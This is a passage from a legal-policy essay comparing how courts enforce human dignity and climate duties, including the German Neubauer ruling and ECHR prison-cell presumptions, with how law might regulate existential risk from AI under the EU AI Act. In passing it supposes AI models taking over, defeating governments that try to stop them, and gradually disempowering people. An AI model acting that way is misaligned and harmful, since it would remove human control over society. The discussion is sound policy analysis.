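For less obvious threats to dignity, the Act relies on assessments. Under Article 27, public bodies and private firms that provide public services must assess how most kinds of high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they use one, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*. Companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*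 (Mantelero, 2024) discusses the key elements of a model template. The July amendment requires the AI Office to produce a questionnaire. It also postponed the duty to assess until 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

### The value choices inside a risk score

Anyone who fills in such a questionnaire still has to decide what counts as a threat to dignity. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) find in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that nobody has developed the concept far enough to supply criteria for assessing AI systems. The object formula forbids treating people as mere objects. A bank that rejects a loan applicant because of statistics about other people arguably does this, but banks did much the same with paper forms. Applying the formula therefore requires someone to decide where acceptable sorting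 ends.

Orwat and colleagues give eight reasons to be wary of turning rights into numbers. A metric can look objective even though choosing it involves a value judgment. Common measures of privacy, for example, cover how well a system keeps people anonymous but not whether people who feel watched stop speaking freely. The right metric also depends on the setting. Doctors usually worry more about missing a disease than about a false alarm, while criminal courts worry more about convicting an innocent person. Measuring violations on a scale also suggests that small ones are acceptable.

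Consider a tool that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, and wrongly labels 1% of them as dangerous. If courts use it on 200,000 people, the number it mislabels is

0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000

Orwat and colleagues argue that accepting a 1% error rate, which an engineer might consider good, can mean accepting violations of dignity if the errors lead to wrongful imprisonment. But human judges also make mistakes, and a state that accepted no errors could not run criminal courts. The state can owe everyone a fair hearing and an appeal without guaranteeing a correct verdict.

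Orwat and colleagues' criticism of who makes these choices is harder to answer. The Act leaves many of them to standards bodies, the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them. None of these has a democratic mandate, and the companies have a financial interest in what is decided. Courts can correct the choices later, but only if somebody sues, and a judgment about one person's case is hard to turn into a design rule for every system. Orwat and colleagues would prefer the law to define in advance when automated decisions are forbidden, for instance when the organisation can't explain its criteria to the person affected. The Code of Practice for frontier models has the same weakness as the Act.

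Grading risks to dignity is also circular. In safety regulation, scientists usually estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would hurt, and politicians decide whether that is acceptable. With dignity the two steps merge, because nobody can estimate the harm without first judging how badly the treatment offends dignity. The Act lets the Commission add systems to its high-risk list if they are at least as risky as those already on it. The Act gives factors to consider, but no method for deciding whether a system that marks exams threatens people's rights more than one that screens asylum seekers.

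Extinction is easier to define than dignity. Whether everyone has died is a question of fact, so experts could in principle estimate the chance and let legislators choose the limit. Disempowerment is more like dignity, because people would first have to agree on which decisions humans should keep making.

### Contested ideas and forbidden trade-offs

Courts have managed to apply the concept of human dignity despite disagreeing about some cases. They agree that slavery violates dignity, but not on whether laser games do. A statute on existential risk could likewise cover extinction and a violent takeover, and leave the disputed outcomes for later. It would then miss gradual disempowerment, which is a real loss, but it would still be worth having, just as a ban on torture is worth having even though it doesn't settle whether laser games violate dignity.

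Both ideas also resist trade-offs, though for different reasons. In the hijacked airliner case, the German court refused to weigh the passengers' lives against others because dignity forbids a type of act. With existential risk, the possible loss is so large that it outweighs almost anything else. As a result, a government can always comply with a rule against shooting down innocent passengers by not firing, but it can't comply with a rule against taking any risk of extinction, because every policy carries some. Even a ban on AI does, since the banned AI might have helped to stop a pandemic.

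A legislature could get around this by forbidding an act, such as giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, instead of a risk. The ban could be absolute, and a court could enforce it without estimating a probability. But it would protect people only from dangers that legislators had thought of. The German judges also left open what citizens might have to sacrifice if the whole community's survival were at stake.

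### Three square metres and 10²⁵ operations

Dignity became easiest to enforce when judges found something narrower to measure. The European Court of Human Rights' presumption about prison cells and the AI Act's presumption about training compute have a similar structure:

| | Prison cell | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | less than 3 square metres per prisoner | more than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| What the law presumes | degrading treatment | high-impact capabilities |
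| Who must disprove it | the government | the developer |
| Do precautions count? | yes, such as time outside the cell | no |
| If the trigger isn't met | the prisoner can still win on other evidence | the Commission can still designate the model |
| Consequence | a violation of the Convention | extra duties |

In both cases, the party with the records has to do most of the explaining. That method carries over well to existential risk because it depends on who holds the evidence, not on the kind of harm.

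Floor space and compute are less alike as measurements. A crowded cell is degrading partly because it lacks space, but computation harms nobody by itself. The compute needed to build an equally capable model also keeps falling, while the floor space a prisoner needs stays the same.

The different treatment of precautions makes sense. A finding against a prison is a judgement on how the prisoner lived, so time outdoors is relevant. The AI Act's presumption only determines which developers must manage systemic risk. If good safeguards could rebut the presumption, a developer could escape the duty to maintain them.

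### Checking the calculation

The German ruling on unemployment benefit suggests another way to avoid measuring dignity or existential risk directly. The court reviewed how lawmakers had reached the benefit amount instead of setting the amount itself. The EU's Code similarly requires developers to define measurable risk tiers and state in advance which ones they will accept. An official who can't tell whether a model might end humanity can still notice that the developer tested it without the tools customers use, just as the German judges noticed that officials had left out the cost of education.

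In Germany, though, elected lawmakers did the calculation, and independent judges could compare it with a survey of what poor households spend. Under the Code, the company that will profit from the model chooses the acceptable tier, and no survey of catastrophes exists. The German recalculation also raised the adult payment by only €5, so AI companies might likewise write better documents but release the same models. This is a good reason to give the reviewer power over the result as well, a power the German court used in 2012 to raise payments to asylum seekers.

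### Known facts and forecasts

When the European Court of Human Rights decided Kristijan Muršić's case, it knew the size of his cell, how many men shared it and for how many days. A court deciding whether an AI model posed an existential risk would have no victim and no finished event to examine.

However, courts have sometimes enforced dignity in advance. German judges invalidated the power to shoot down airliners before any minister had used it. But they could assume that there was a plane with innocent people aboard and an order to fire, and decide whether the order would be lawful. They didn't have to determine how often hijackings happen. A judge in an AI case can't assume that the model will take over, because the two sides dispute that.

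The new ban on AI-generated intimate images is a closer parallel because it depends on predicting what a system will do. It is enforceable because an investigator can get the system to produce such images under controlled conditions. Courts can therefore work with testable forecasts. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but they cannot test whether it would defeat every government that tried to stop it.

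Courts also learn from their mistakes about dignity. Canada's Supreme Court adopted a dignity test in 1999 and abandoned it after nine years of criticism. Some people perhaps lost cases they should have won, but the court could still correct its mistake. If a threshold for existential risk is too lax, the resulting catastrophe may leave nobody to correct it.

Regulators can still learn from smaller incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach, but less than they would need to know about a takeover. A threshold that is too strict is easier to correct than one that is too lax, because a legislature can repeal it, which is a reason to lean towards caution. But caution can also permanently harm some people, such as patients who die waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to discover.

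### Values and facts

The two sides in Manuel Wackenheim's case disagreed about whether a man may choose to let people throw him for entertainment, not about what happened in the discotheques. Disagreements about extinction are mostly about how likely it is. Someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at one in a million can agree completely that it would be terrible.

The disputes over human dignity and existential risk both involve questions of fact and questions of value. The German court that upheld the ban on laser games was partly worried that the games would encourage contempt for other people, which a psychologist could investigate. People who agree on the chance of extinction may still disagree about how much future generations count, or how much risk is worth taking for a cure for cancer.

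A court can settle a dispute about values for legal purposes, as France's highest administrative court did when it ruled that mayors could ban dwarf-throwing. But a ruling that an AI model is safe would not make it safe. Countries can also live with different answers about dignity, as Germany and Britain did with laser games, but if one country wrongly permits a model that could kill everyone, other countries' bans won't protect them.

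Evidence can resolve disputes about facts, so the law on existential risk might one day be more certain than the law on dignity will ever be. There is little sign of this so far, since months of argument barely brought the two groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament closer together on extinction. Climate scientists have come much closer to agreement, and a German court has used their results.

### The *Neubauer* case

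Since 1994, Article 20a of Germany's Basic Law has required the state to protect the natural foundations of life, with responsibility for future generations. It does not specify a temperature, date or quantity of gas. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) decided the *Neubauer* case in March of that year. The complainants included people from Germany's coast and islands, some of them minors, and people living in Bangladesh and Nepal. They challenged a 2019 law that required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 55% below their 1990 level by 2030 but set no limits for later years. They argued, among other things, that they had a right to a future consistent with human dignity.

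The ruling did not rest on that right. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), judges can enforce Article 20a even though its wording is open. Parliament had made it more definite by adopting the goal of the Paris Agreement, which is to keep global warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. Scientists can convert a temperature into the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit, and the German Advisory Council on the Environment had calculated Germany's share. From 2020, the country had 6.7 gigatonnes left for a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C. At about 0.65 gigatonnes a year, roughly what Germany emitted in 2020, this budget would last

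6.7 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 10 years

The court would not use the budget as an exact limit, because the budget depended on uncertain assumptions. It still held that lawmakers must take account of mere indications of serious or irreversible damage, if they are reliable enough. On that basis it could not find that the 2019 law breached the duty to protect the climate. The law failed instead because it allowed Germany to use most of the budget by 2030, which would leave younger people to make drastic cuts that could restrict almost every freedom they had. The court gave Parliament until the end of 2022 to set out how emissions would fall after 2030.

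Parliament acted within months and also raised the 2030 target to 65%. Later governments changed the law again, and International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* reports a complaint that Germany no longer complies with the ruling. At most, the judgment required the state to plan ahead, and the judges never found that Germany had taken too great a risk of catastrophe.

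### What climate law had that AI law lacks

The German judges could start from a goal Parliament had already adopted. No legislature has set a comparable goal for AI, such as a minimum level of human control. An American court would also have no duty like the one in Article 20a to enforce, since the US Constitution does not generally require the government to protect people from private harm.

The judges could also rely on a way to convert the goal into a quantity of emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, and warming rises roughly in line with total emissions. A unit of training compute has no such fixed effect, because one developer can use it to build a harmless translator and another to build a hacking tool. MIRI's proposed compute limits resemble an emissions budget, but nobody can calculate how much risk each additional FLOP creates.

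AI law may simply be younger than climate law. Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which publishes the global carbon budgets, in 1988, and adopted the Paris Agreement 27 years later. AI researchers may also find better measures in time. However, climate scientists were studying a gas whose properties stayed the same and could check their predictions against measured temperatures, whereas AI researchers are studying systems that companies replace every few months.

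Part of *Neubauer* applies to the argument that a country shouldn't restrict AI while its rivals keep developing it. The Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany could not excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions, and that it had to seek international cooperation and avoid giving other countries a reason to undermine that cooperation. The duty to cooperate makes just as much sense for AI. The rule against pointing to other countries is harder to transfer, because every tonne of carbon dioxide Germany avoids helps a little, while a country that gives up a dangerous model may gain almost no safety if a rival builds the same one.

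The court's reasoning about future freedom may be the most useful part for AI. It protected young people from a law that would irreversibly narrow their future choices, without requiring a death toll or a single incident. Somebody could make a similar complaint if a government handed important decisions to AI systems in a way that later generations could not reverse. Such a complaint would address gradual disempowerment better than California's definition of catastrophic risk does. But in *Neubauer* the future restrictions were predictable, because the constitution would eventually require deep cuts in emissions. A complainant in an AI case would have to prove that people could not take the decisions back, perhaps years before anyone had tried to.
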